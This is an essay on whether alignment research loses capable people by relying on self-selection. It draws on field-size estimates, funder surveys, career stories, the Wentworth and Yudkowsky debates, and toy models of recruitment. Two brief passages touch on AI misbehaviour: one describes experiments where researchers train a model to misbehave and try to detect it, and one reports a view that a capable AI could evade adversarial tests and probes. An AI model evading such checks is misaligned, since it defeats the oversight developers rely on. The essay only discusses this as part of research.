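# Does relying on self-selection lose alignment research talent?

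## How people enter alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them from causing serious harm. Researchers look inside neural networks to work out how they reach their answers, test models for dangerous abilities, or try out ways of supervising a system that is better at a task than its supervisor. People in the field often use the broader term AI safety, which also covers policy and governance work. Most of them entered through self-selection, meaning they came across the subject, grew interested and applied for something. Relying on self-selection may miss people who could have done the work well. How many it misses matters to anyone deciding whether to fund training for people who apply or efforts to find people who don't.

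The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, September 2025) estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on the non-technical side, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. McAleese listed every organisation he could find, including 67 active on the technical side, and guessed the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. This method misses people at large companies who spend part of the week on safety. One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen with each revision, and inferred that the true total might be 50% higher, or even double. McAleese attributed some of the rise to a change in how he modelled each organisation's growth.

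The total of 1,100 may be an undercount for another reason. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, mostly online, and nearly 1,000 of its former students now hold full-time AI safety jobs, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. If both figures were right, one course provider would have taught almost everyone in the field, which is hard to believe. Either the two sources define the field differently or the total is too low. Even if the total were doubled, the field would still be small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. On McAleese's figures, a hundred capable researchers who never entered the field would equal about a sixth of its technical workforce.

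### The steps of entry

A person who ends up in alignment research has heard of the field, seriously considered working in it, applied for a place, been chosen, and stayed. People can drop out at each step, for different reasons.

It has become easy to hear about the dangers of AI without being exposed to the field that works on them. Exposure here means contact with a field, through people, places or writing, that is close enough to make it a career one could consider. Scrolling past a post falls far short of that. In September 2026, a post by Jacob Coxon about the dangers of AI passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared it with a nearly identical post from May 2024, in which Jan Leike explained his resignation from OpenAI, and which drew 6.1 million. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) includes career stories collected by Asya Bergal, who makes grants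 at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work. In one of them, Max Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would come in his lifetime and that it mattered a great deal how it went. He had no idea that anyone was working on the problem, and he had no contact with people who shared his concern until college.

Whether people take the field seriously seems to depend heavily on whom they spend time with. Adam Kaufman, now at the safety research group Redwood Research, knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening if anyone built it, but assumed that nobody would for a long while. He then joined a reading group at Harvard, and thinks he probably would not have considered a career in the subject without being around clever people who planned to pursue one. Bergal speculates from anecdotes that people commonly follow the topic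 online in a rather detached way, and start to think about changing career when they meet others at the same point in their careers.

Applying takes work. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* described months of trying to enter the field, mostly without success by then. This involved reading faculty pages, then possible mentors' pages, then many project descriptions. People now commonly apply for fellowships, which pay them to do research under a mentor for some weeks or months. The programme or employer then chooses whom to accept, and some jobs draw hundreds of applicants.

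Whether people stay in the field can depend on money and confidence. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, had read about AI risk since his first week at university and had trained in machine learning to work on it. He still worried about whether the move was financially responsible and how it would affect a stable career. A personal grant convinced him, partly because he no longer had an excuse and partly because someone had thought he was worth funding.

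### Who makes the first move

In self-selection, entry depends on a person finding the field, wanting to join and putting themselves forward. In active search, people in the field look for capable people who have not come forward and approach them. The two differ in who makes the first move, which can change from one step of entry to the next.

Under pure self-selection, a student comes across a book on alignment, finds a call for applications and applies. The organisation chooses among its applicants, and newcomers who finish a fellowship look for the next post themselves. Under pure active search, someone in the field looks at existing evidence of ability, such as a thesis, a series of papers or a contest result. They then write to the person who produced it, who may never have thought about AI, to explain the problem and offer a trial project. If the project goes well, they offer a job.

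Almost all of the field's recruitment mixes self-selection with active outreach. University groups put up posters and hand out books, but this reaches only people who happen to be on that campus, and students still have to turn up. Once a student attends regularly, the organisers may take the initiative and press them to apply for opportunities. 80,000 Hours says such groups can drastically increase the number of entrants but easily fall apart without strong organisers. People who use career advisers make the first move by asking for a conversation, and the adviser then suggests openings and makes introductions that they would not have sought alone.

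Some recent schemes do more to seek out candidates. In November 2026 Anthropic took applications for a residency aimed at professors in quantitative disciplines, technical founders and senior engineers. It required no background in machine learning, and the pay, equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, was set to suit the people the company wanted. A physicist who would be good at the work must still see the announcement and apply. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research institute, also seeks referrals. In its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), it asks readers who know somebody suitable for its fellowships to pass on that person's details. Candidates can be found this way before they have taken any step themselves, but only if a friend who follows the field refers them.

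Even the people whom the field recruited most actively had often taken a first step on their own. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI risk, told Bergal that what mattered for him was that established people sought him out specifically, including acquaintances at Stanford who asked for his help. But he had first come close to the community years earlier, when he searched online for the most effective charities. Few published stories describe people who were recruited without taking any step themselves. The closest cases are probably summer programmes that recruit teenagers who do well in mathematics contests.

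### What entrants say influenced them

The best data on which of these routes people took come from two surveys the funder itself ran in 2020 and 2023. Each went to a few hundred people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. These people included employees of AI companies, staff of technical and policy organisations, people who run training programmes, and promising newcomers, so the results describe a wider group than alignment researchers. In the 2020 survey, which Eli Rose wrote up, the funder asked people for their life stories and their views of particular organisations. It concentrated on people for whom any influence was likely to be fairly recent, because it wanted to know what was working at the time.

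Respondents answered one open-ended question about the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path, which could include a partner or curiosity. Bergal sorted the answers by hand into groups she calls somewhat subjective, and published the 2023 results for 329 people.

| Influence named in the top four, 2023 | Share | People (of 329) |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 25% | 82 |
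| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective Altruism Global conferences, including regional ones | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Toby Ord's writing | 4% | 12 |
| MATS, a research fellowship | 2% | 6 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 2% | 5 |

Yudkowsky is an early and prolific writer on the dangers of AI. MacAskill, Bostrom and Ord are philosophers who have written books about doing good or about threats to humanity's survival. Effective altruism, the movement behind the conferences, tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways to do the most good. In all, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

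Bergal lists several reasons to treat these figures with care. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations that recruit and train people, which would tend to inflate the share who name such organisations. The surveyor was also the funder, which may have made respondents think first of its own grantees and so raised the 60% further. Her team tries to correct for both problems when it uses the data, but the published table is uncorrected. The figure is also used in advocacy. Bergal presents it in an essay urging more people to take up this kind of work, and 80,000 Hours, which receives money from the same funder and came second in the table, repeats it as evidence that recruiting and training people is effective. The order of the items is probably more reliable than their size.

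The 2023 survey is also dated. It mostly covers influences from 2020 to 2022, before the public was used to talking with chatbots. MATS was new then, and the online course that five people named has since grown into BlueDot's much larger operation. Bergal also thinks that many people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that it is now more common to encounter AI safety directly. If she is right, the conferences and the philosophers' books would score lower today, although she expects university groups, written work and training programmes in general to remain important.

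The table lists organisations, events and writers but no friends or acquaintances, although respondents were free to name a person. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which covered the wider effective altruism movement, 38.7% of respondents cited personal contacts as having done most for their ability to have a positive impact, ahead of the 80,000 Hours website at 37.1% and local or student groups at 25.6%. The question and population were different, so these percentages can't be applied to the table. But they suggest that some of what people credit to "a university group" is due to two or three individuals they met there.

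### Two careers

Chance played a large part in how Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, entered alignment research. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction by Yudkowsky, which led him to the forum LessWrong and to effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he made friends in the same circles at a summer programme, and at Cambridge he spent time with the effective altruism group. Even so, he expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague".

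In his second year, an adviser at 80,000 Hours persuaded him on a call that he could look into the field without first being sure he wanted to spend his life in it. The adviser also put him in touch with people doing the work, some of whom he already knew but says he had lacked the initiative to write to. Then the pandemic made a master's degree unattractive. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on three research internships. After that he took an offer from Anthropic, where he had what he calls a fantastic mentor, Chris Olah. He says that by then it was more or less settled that he would stay in the field.

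Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy of Ord's book *The Precipice* as a first-year student at Harvard. The university had no formal AI safety group at the time, but he joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about threats to human survival. He then attended a long workshop in California and a winter training camp, interned at Redwood Research, and led the student group that had since formed. Asked what had made the difference, Wu pointed to the students who had noticed him early. "They made sure to bump me to apply to things," he told Bergal, and he thinks he would have been much less likely to go to the training camp without them.

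Bergal chose these stories to illustrate her data and says they are cherry-picked, so they don't show how common such paths are. They are more useful for showing when encouragement helped. Both men already had the ability and some of the interest, but they hesitated to apply until a conversation or a push from a friend got them over a fairly low barrier. Someone just as able, at a university without a weekly dinner, might have taken the job in finance. But Nanda kept returning to the subject for six or seven years, and may have entered the field anyway.

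Other people in the same collection fall between these readings. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker, credits a grant and a fellowship with starting his career, but thinks he would probably have entered AI governance anyway. Catherine Brewer guesses that friends in Oxford who thought about AI safety sped her up by perhaps six months, though she adds that this led to her first fellowship. So a programme that someone lists among their top four influences may have changed their career or only started it sooner.

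### The people no survey reached

All of this evidence comes from people who entered the field or were close to entering it, so it provides no direct information about the people self-selection may have lost.

The same survey answers are consistent with a large loss of talent or none, depending on what share of comparable students had a university group nearby, which the survey did not measure. Of the 329 respondents, 82 named a university group. This example assumes for simplicity that they were the only respondents with a group within reach, and it counts as comparable all students with the same ability and temperament, including those who went elsewhere. If only 5% of comparable students had a group nearby, that 5% supplied a quarter of the entrants, so they entered at about six times the rate of students without one. Had every student had a group, and had the groups worked equally well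 everywhere, there would have been about 1,640 entrants (82 divided by 0.05) instead of 329, so the field would have lost about 1,300 people. If 25% had a group nearby, the two rates were the same, so the groups made no difference to the total and the field lost nobody for lack of one.

Even that number would not measure the effect of the groups alone, because they have tended to start at universities such as Harvard, Cambridge and Stanford, which differ from others in many ways that also affect careers. A higher rate of entry there would be due partly to the group and partly to those other differences.

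People who build the field know about this blind spot. 80,000 Hours concedes that it is hard to survey people who don't get involved, though it thinks few give up on AI safety after one bad impression. It also warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, since they tend to have high standards and good alternatives. If so, the field would lose some of its most valuable potential researchers, and organisers would be unlikely to notice, because people who leave after one dull meeting, or never come, don't fill in surveys. Researchers in other subjects have avoided this problem by starting with everyone who might have entered a field, such as all the children who scored above some mark on a test, and finding out years later who did. Nobody has yet done this for alignment research, which is too young to have such records.

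Without direct evidence, people who have thought about recruitment rely on different assumptions about who stays away. Some think that waiting for volunteers loses many capable people, because hearing about the field at the right moment from the right person is largely luck. Others consider self-selection a useful filter. They argue that finding the subject unaided and persisting with it are signs of the motivation and judgement that research requires, so most people who never come forward would not have done well. Still others think that attracting more applicants would do little good, because there are already too few mentors and jobs for the people who apply.

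## The case that waiting for volunteers loses capable people

The case for a large loss of talent needs four premises to be true: many people who could do alignment research have never seriously encountered it, some of them would join if they did, those who joined would do good work, and finding them would cost less than that work is worth. For example, thousands of gifted physicists may know nothing about alignment, but the field loses nothing if none of them would ever leave physics. Economists have made a similar argument about "lost Einsteins", children who have the ability to become inventors but never come into contact with one.

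### Capable people who have not met the field

Mathematicians are probably the clearest current example. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026) describes academics watching amateurs use a chatbot to prove theorems that would once have made a career. Senior researchers are leaving for the big AI companies, and others wonder whether their life's work still matters. When the post's author tried to tell colleagues in 2025 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, they stared in disbelief. A year later they still stared, but they also asked what they should do. In a comment, the author added that droves of academics were considering jobs at AI companies without having heard the basic arguments that AI could be catastrophic.

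This is one person's impression, and recruiting mathematicians for alignment was only a "stretch goal" of the post. Still, these mathematicians clearly have technical ability and are deciding what to do next, so hearing about alignment could matter more to them now than at almost any other time. They have heard plenty about AI but lack contact with someone who can tell them what a mathematician might do about its risks. The post's author had no good answer either.

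Some people in the field have tried to write down such an answer. *Math for AI safety* (2026) offers mathematicians a set of open problems and advises them to pick one whose language they already know, reduce it to the simplest interesting case and start proving things. The *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge* similarly invited physicists to work on problems such as whether their methods could give a firmer theoretical basis to interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. However, both invitations reach only the mathematicians and physicists who come across them.

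The field may also be missing people later in their careers. In *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, the organisers of the MATS fellowship wrote that about 10% of their fellows were postdocs, researchers in the first years after a doctorate, and that they wanted more. In their advertising, they relied on others in AI safety to reach such people, and they doubted that anyone was doing so adequately.

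*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) considers a much wider pool, about 3 million consultants at IT firms. The researchers assembled a worldwide sample of consultancies that work on machine learning, used LinkedIn résumés to estimate how many of their staff could do technical research, and tested ability in a work trial lasting several days. This is close to active search, but a consultant who does well in a trial may not want to spend a career on alignment. A funder could perhaps get around this by hiring the firm.

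### Whether they would join and do good work

Nobody seems to have approached a random sample of capable outsiders and counted how many joined the field. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal instead relies on what entrants told her. She considers whether careers are too chaotic to influence on purpose, but rejects the idea because so many people who now do useful work credit a programme set up to influence careers.

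One of them is Max Nadeau, who knew of nobody working on the problem when he was in high school. In 2022 he went to a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, and he calls going there "extremely random". Another participant offered him a job teaching at a machine learning bootcamp and gave him three weeks to learn the material. He stayed six weeks instead of the three days he had planned. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood Research, where he got to know the person who later offered him a job in grantmaking.

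If one invitation made this much difference, some people who never got one would presumably have done as well with it. But the field can recover those people only if it can do deliberately what happened to Nadeau by luck. We also can't tell from Nadeau's story how many people went to the same workshop and then returned to their previous work.

Some people know about the field, want to help and still don't enter. In December 2024 a physics doctoral student commented on *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, that they had followed LessWrong for years and thought AI was going to kill everyone. They said they had successfully taken on physics projects without the right background. They were willing to be an underpaid assistant to someone with large theoretical ambitions, but their only lead was to look for something interesting at MATS and apply. Another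 reader pointed them to a fellowship that might suit them. This student at least posted a comment, and a shyer but equally able student would have gone unnoticed. A participant in the discussion of Bergal's essay thought that very capable people often stay out because they underrate themselves.

80,000 Hours argues that talent is often heavy-tailed, meaning that the best performers are far more productive than their peers. It reports that even among hundreds of applicants, only a small fraction typically have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. The best candidate is often much stronger than the next, and some organisations struggle to fill the post at all. If so, there can be many applicants and still a shortage of the people employers most want.

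AI may undermine this premise. In March 2026 a commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that half of those who took up AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and therefore argued for putting less effort into the early stages of recruitment. Others replied that most of the value of people in AI safety comes from explaining the risks and helping society respond, or that the ablest newcomers would use AI to learn faster. One said they had seen even university students become useful in less than a year. The objection seems stronger against broad introductory courses than against searching for exceptional people, because as AI improves, fewer people can add to its research, but finding those who can becomes more valuable.

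### The multiplier argument

Supporters of recruitment often justify the time it takes with the multiplier argument. Suppose a researcher with a thirty-year career ahead spends three months persuading an equally able friend to join, and the friend then works in the field for thirty years. Together they contribute 59¾ years of work, compared with thirty from the researcher alone. Bergal calls this the naive case and says it depends on how good the researcher's own work would have been and how easily people of similar talent can be persuaded.

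The gain also depends on what the friend would have done otherwise. If the conversation raised the chance of a thirty-year career by ten percentage points, it added three years on average, which is still twelve times the time the researcher spent. If the friend would have joined anyway and only came six months sooner, as Catherine Brewer guesses about herself, it added six months, or twice the time spent. The argument still holds in both cases, but it is much weaker, and it fails if the researcher has to try many friends before one listens.

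80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to BlueDot, whose staff of seven has taught more than 7,000 people. Its guide estimates that BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers, assuming the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 participants who now work in the field about 10% more likely to join. At 1%, the total would be about ten careers, or one and a half per staff member. The true effect could well be small, because people who take a course on AI safety are often already on their way into the field.

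Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and McAleese's estimates imply that the field grew by about 230 people a year between 2022 and 2025. That is roughly $650,000 for each person added. This figure is very crude, because the grants also paid for research by fellows, public communication and work on other risks, while other funders and the companies themselves also helped the field grow. But it suggests that adding researchers is expensive even when most of them volunteer. The expense could still be worthwhile for someone who goes on to do decades of good work.

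Recruitment can also do harm. Bergal says it may misrepresent the field's ideas to a wide audience, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make the field worse. She names Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto entrepreneur and effective altruism donor later convicted of fraud, as one of several substantial negatives. Her best guess is that the good has outweighed the harm, but she bases this on an overall impression and does not address most counterarguments.

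Bergal goes further and says that many of the people safety organisations now hire would do more good by starting or joining groups that recruit and train others. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her he didn't know how many of those people were capable of it. But he conceded that MATS had done well, and thought that anyone who had followed a rule against working on it in its early days would have been badly wrong.

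Even if all this is right, it only supports recruitment in general. The case for seeking out people who don't come forward also needs evidence that they would respond at a reasonable rate and be about as good as volunteers. Bergal's essay offers little evidence on either point.

### Wentworth's version

John Wentworth, who has mentored fellows at MATS, thinks the field attracts plenty of people, but mostly the wrong ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He says they work on problems where progress is easy and neglect those that will decide whether humanity survives.

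He explains this with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees at a middling university. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance work. Bob gets small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can see that he has results, even though nobody can easily measure whether those results matter for humanity's survival. As this happens across the field, it fills with people like Bob.

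In this model the field loses Alice after she has entered, so simply recruiting more people like her would not help. Wentworth adds a second, psychological mechanism, in which a newcomer gets close to the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin, turns almost by reflex to something easier, and then finds a reason why the easier work is useful.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people who do see a way to begin. In his experience physicists often do, and he puts the required level of intelligence and technical knowledge at "roughly 'physics postdoc'". He doesn't require the qualification itself, and has only an undergraduate degree. He has tried training people without this background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He blames the shortage of people who have it mainly on effective altruism's student clubs, which he thinks supply "pretty standard STEM majors from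 pretty standard schools". He would also keep the new recruits somewhat apart from the existing field so that they don't pick up its habits.

### Replies to Wentworth

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS and once did research there under Wentworth, replied in the comments that this description of the recruits was wrong. He said that only about 20% of fellows in the last four or so rounds were undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, most applicants came through personal recommendations, followed by posts on X, an online course, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. AI safety student groups came sixth. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, university groups were the most common influence. However, applicants may have told MATS where they heard of the fellowship, even if they had first encountered AI safety through a student group years earlier.

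Kidd and Wentworth had also argued about the quality of fellows. In an exchange collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd gave the average age in summer 2024 as 27 and said 12 of the 90 fellows had doctorates, with another 11 working towards one. Many applicants had the highest possible score on a coding test and a general aptitude test. Wentworth judged people by how clever they seemed when he talked to them or watched them present. He thought those who worked on foundational theory were noticeably stronger than those who tested or supervised current models, and suggested comparing the two groups' scores on standard university entrance tests.

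Kidd's figures refute the claim about undergraduates, at least for MATS. They don't show that most fellows have reached the level of a physics postdoc, since about three quarters had not started a doctorate. A test on which many people get full marks can't separate the very good from the exceptional, as Wentworth pointed out about standardised tests. But his impressions from conversation are even weaker evidence, because he may well find people cleverer when they share his taste in problems.

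Kidd's career fits poorly with Wentworth's account. He learned about AI risk through effective altruism while doing a physics doctorate in Queensland, and he helped run the effective altruism group there. So the channel Wentworth blames did bring in at least one physicist, though it led Kidd to run a fellowship rather than work on the problems Wentworth cares about most.

Others doubted that physicists would want to come. One commenter, an organiser in France, had already tried recruiting for intellect. He held a symposium on a central alignment problem and invited medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students of the École normale supérieure, the most selective university in the country. In his experience, the people who succeeded in the field long term were instead those who were motivated, had read Yudkowsky's essays, reasoned carefully and were willing to publish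 their work online. He predicted that few in a room full of skilled physicists would care about alignment, and that even those few would not produce good work.

This is the closest thing to a test in the debate, and it is evidence against searching on ability alone. But it was small, and the organiser gave no numbers and allowed that his guests may have been too young. Holding a symposium is also a much weaker way to recruit people than offering a paid position with a mentor. Another person who had worked on recruitment in France pointed out that they had never tried to recruit doctoral students for alignment.

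A further objection was that the hard problems may demand something other than raw intelligence. One commenter thought they required originality, independent judgement and a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before special relativity. Wentworth answered that he had chosen physicists mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, which lets them recognise when a problem is similar to one they know. He thought that people who stayed motivated could learn most of this by themselves. Both sides therefore think that ability without persistence is not enough, but they differ on whether a recruiter can find or encourage persistence in people who have not come forward.

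Wentworth's diagnosis also depends on his view that Bob's work is nearly useless, which many alignment researchers reject. Kidd called Wentworth's verdict on the two research problems massively overconfident. Another commenter recalled that many academics had disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and that almost nobody noticed the first major paper on how models improve with scale. Both turned out to be important. If experts misjudged those, it's hard to be sure which alignment work is a dead end. When LessWrong users reviewed the essay a year later, one found its account of recruitment insightful and another dismissed its proposal to recruit cleverer people as uninteresting. Someone who thinks Bob is doing well can still believe that the field overlooks good physicists, but would then want to recruit them to add to the good researchers it has, rather than to make up for poor ones.

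### A model of the loss

Suppose N people could do good alignment research. A share e of them has been exposed to the field, and a share p of those exposed enters it, so N × e × p people enter. Of those who have not been exposed, a share q would enter if someone reached them, so waiting for volunteers loses N × (1 − e) × q capable people.

As an illustration, if N = 10,000, e = 0.10 and p = 0.05, then 1,000 capable people have been exposed, 50 of them have entered, and 9,000 have not been exposed. If q is 0.02, the field is losing 180 people, more than three times the 50 who have entered. If q is 0.001, it is losing nine.

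If a tenth of capable people have been exposed, the loss relative to the present field is nine times q divided by p, whatever the value of N. The field would be missing as many people as it has if q were about 0.0056, or one in 180. Waiting would therefore lose half of the field's potential researchers even if an outsider were only about a ninth as likely to join as someone already exposed.

There are good reasons to expect q to be lower than p. People who already like the subject are more likely to encounter it, because they go looking for it, join the reading group and make friends there. People the field has not reached would include many who saw a headline about AI risk and did not want to read further. Some have careers they enjoy. An email from a stranger is also likely to persuade fewer people than a term of weekly dinners.

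But q depends on how people are reached, and it could exceed p. Many people who count as exposed have only attended a few meetings, and nobody has offered them a place. A mathematician who is already worried about the future of the profession might respond well to a personal letter, a suitable problem and a year's salary. People who think self-selection loses a lot of talent tend to imagine this kind of approach, while sceptics tend to imagine a mass mailing.

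The cost of recruiting also depends on q. At q = 0.02 a recruiter must approach 50 capable people to gain one researcher, and at q = 0.001 the number is 1,000. If each approach takes $500 of staff time, a new researcher costs $25,000 in the first case and $500,000 in the second, not including training. Both figures assume that the recruiter can tell who is capable and that the field has a place for each person who agrees to come. If only one in ten of the people approached could do the work, and the recruiter had to approach all of them to find out, the cost would be ten times higher.

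### What a larger pool does for the best researcher

If progress in alignment depends on a few outstanding people, the ability of the field's best researcher may matter more than the number of researchers it gains. How much that ability rises as the field grows depends heavily on how talent is distributed. If research ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 50 people drawn at random will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about 16% of people are more than one above the mean.) The best of 230 people will on average be about 2.8 above it, so a field with more than four times as many researchers would have a best researcher only about half a standard deviation better.

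The gain is much larger if output follows a heavy-tailed distribution. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, doubling an output threshold cuts the number of people above it to a quarter. The expected output of the best person then grows roughly with the square root of the group's size. Expanding the group from 50 to 230 people, a factor of 4.6, would therefore multiply the best researcher's expected output by about 2.1.

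| Share of unexposed people who would enter (q) | Extra entrants | Total | Approaches per extra entrant | Best researcher, normal distribution | Best researcher, Pareto law (present field = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reached | 0 | 50 | – | 2.25 SD | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 59 | 1,000 | 2.3 SD | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 180 | 230 | 50 | 2.8 SD | 2.1 |
| 0.05 (same as p) | 450 | 500 | 20 | 3.0 SD | 3.2 |

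The last row assumes that exposure is pure luck, so people who have never encountered the field would join as readily as those who have. This is an extreme case, but it shows why Wentworth and 80,000 Hours both have reason to care how unequal researchers are, even though they disagree about whom the field should recruit. If a few researchers contribute far more than the rest, even a search that takes a lot of resources could be worthwhile if it finds one of them.

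These calculations also assume that the people the field has missed are, on average, as talented as those it has. The table overstates the value of a search if the best people tend to find the subject unaided, because a search would then bring in weaker researchers, and understates it if the best people are the least likely to volunteer because they already have good careers. Which is closer to the truth depends on whether ability or exposure has more influence on who enters the field, whether recruiters can recognise talent in people who haven't yet done alignment research, and whether people who needed persuading stay.

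## The case that self-selection is a useful filter

In the earlier example, 50 capable people had entered the field and 9,000 had never encountered it. A defender of self-selection would reply that the 9,000 probably differ from the 50 in important ways. People who find the subject, come to care about it and keep applying have shown qualities that test scores don't measure, and alignment research may need these qualities more than most work does. Someone who has to be persuaded to join may lack them, and could make the field worse by joining for the money.

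### Noticing the danger unprompted

Yudkowsky (2022) holds the most demanding version of this view. In *AGI Ruin*, he made 43 points about why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and said that reading them could not turn anyone into a core alignment researcher. He considered a peer to be someone who could have written the list from scratch without prompting. He was sure that it contained mistakes, but thought that finding and fixing them took the same ability as writing it. He had worked out the dangers without anyone arguing him into them, and he had little hope of good work from people who had waited for someone else's argument. He did not know how to teach this ability, but guessed that it had to do with security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail.

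If there may be no chance to recover from a powerful AI's first serious failure, researchers have to find flaws before anything goes wrong. Someone who sees a flaw only after a colleague points it out is little help in finding new ones. People who worried about AI when hardly anyone else did had already done a little of this work, and employers generally trust a sample of someone's work more than a promise to do it.

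Yudkowsky also doubted that success in other fields would transfer. Mathematicians and engineers soon find out whether an answer is right, so a brilliant record there doesn't show that someone can work without such feedback. He therefore thought a funder could not pay proven geniuses $5 million each and expect great alignment work. They would not know where the real difficulties lay, and neither they nor the funder could tell good work from bad. This counts against Wentworth's proposal to recruit physicists. But Yudkowsky conceded that very talented people had a better chance than a random person, especially if they were in their twenties, interested and well read.

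The test has a large gap as an argument against looking for people, because someone who has never encountered the question has not failed it. A topologist who has spent ten years on four-dimensional spaces has had no reason to look for flaws in an alignment plan. Even Yudkowsky acknowledged in the comments on his post that writers such as Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler and Vernor Vinge had in effect told him the subject was important, though he had reached his conclusions about the danger himself. A fairer test would give people the question without the known answers. A recruiter could do this in an afternoon by giving a candidate a plan for controlling a powerful AI and asking what could go wrong.

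A test that counts being persuaded against a person would also exclude most volunteers. Many respondents to the 2023 survey credited a university group, a careers charity or Yudkowsky's own writing. Yudkowsky thought poorly of the field that self-selection had produced, and said that almost everyone in it worked on problems where they could appear to succeed. He wrote that in a world that was going to survive, half the people entering string theory would have gone into alignment instead. So he seems to believe that outsiders have much of the talent the field needs, but not that the field can get it by paying them.

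Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, rejected the test itself in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He described the list as mostly points that people had made before. He thought it reflected Yudkowsky's particular interests, so other good researchers had no strong reason to write it. He offered a counterexample, his centre's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's imaginary Alice worked on. By his count, the report covered at least ten difficulties that were as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. About half of the report's difficulties were also in the list, and he considered the others, if anything, more important.

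Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), a blogger who follows AI closely, agreed with much of Yudkowsky's list in *On AGI Ruin* but doubted that other people's failure to write one proved much. He estimated that at most a handful of people in AI safety had written enough to be able to do it. Others might have understood the dangers equally well but lacked the skill, or been too modest to try. He also thought that people could learn security mindset, since he had once had none and had picked some up from Yudkowsky's examples. Recruiters could look for it among people who work in security. His impression of his own progress is weak evidence, but Yudkowsky offered no better evidence that training would fail.

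The test was meant for people who would develop new theory, but much alignment work today is experimental. For example, researchers train a model to misbehave, try to detect the misbehavior, and measure how often they succeed. Christiano accepted that the final attempt to align a very powerful system may have to work the first time, but argued that people can still learn a lot from experiments before then. When researchers can get this kind of feedback, success in another experimental science is better evidence that a person will do well in alignment research.

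Some people think these experiments will not help when it matters. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one participant agreed that adversarial tests and probes of a model's inner workings let developers safely train somewhat stronger systems, but expected a capable enough AI to evade them. Someone who believes this has good reason to look for people who can found new theories and to be sceptical of other credentials. But Yudkowsky's test is a poor guide for an organisation that needs twenty people to run experiments.

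### Drive where feedback is scarce

Researchers may need a strong wish to solve the alignment problem even if someone else introduced them to it. A theorist can go years without a result, and a supervisor often can't tell slow progress from a dead end. An employer in that position can't pay for good work or penalise a lack of effort, so it has to rely on researchers who care.

Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, made a similar argument precise in a model of rural health workers. In a simple version, a worker with talent t who puts in effort x produces 2x + t. Effort costs the worker x². The worker also cares about the people who benefit, to a degree c between 0 and 1, and receives a fixed wage. Their total satisfaction is then:

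c × (2x + t) − x² + wage

This is highest when x = c, so effort depends only on how much the worker cares, not on the wage. Output is 2c + t, so a worker with c = 0.9 produces as much as one with c = 0.4 whose talent is one point higher.

If people who care more are more likely to volunteer, volunteering is evidence that someone cares. Suppose that 20% of capable people have the drive for alignment research, and that 15% of them enter the field once exposed to it, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Of the 1,000 exposed people in the earlier example, 30 with the drive and 20 without it would enter, for the same total of 50. So 60% of entrants would have the drive, three times the share among all capable people.

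The 9,000 people who were never exposed to the field have not yet gone through this filter. If drive is as common among them as among those who were exposed, 1,800 of them have it. A recruiter could tell them about the field and let them decide. At the same rates, 270 people with drive and 180 without it would join, and joining would be as strong a sign of drive as it was for the first 50. In practice the numbers would be lower, because driven people are more likely to have found the field already.

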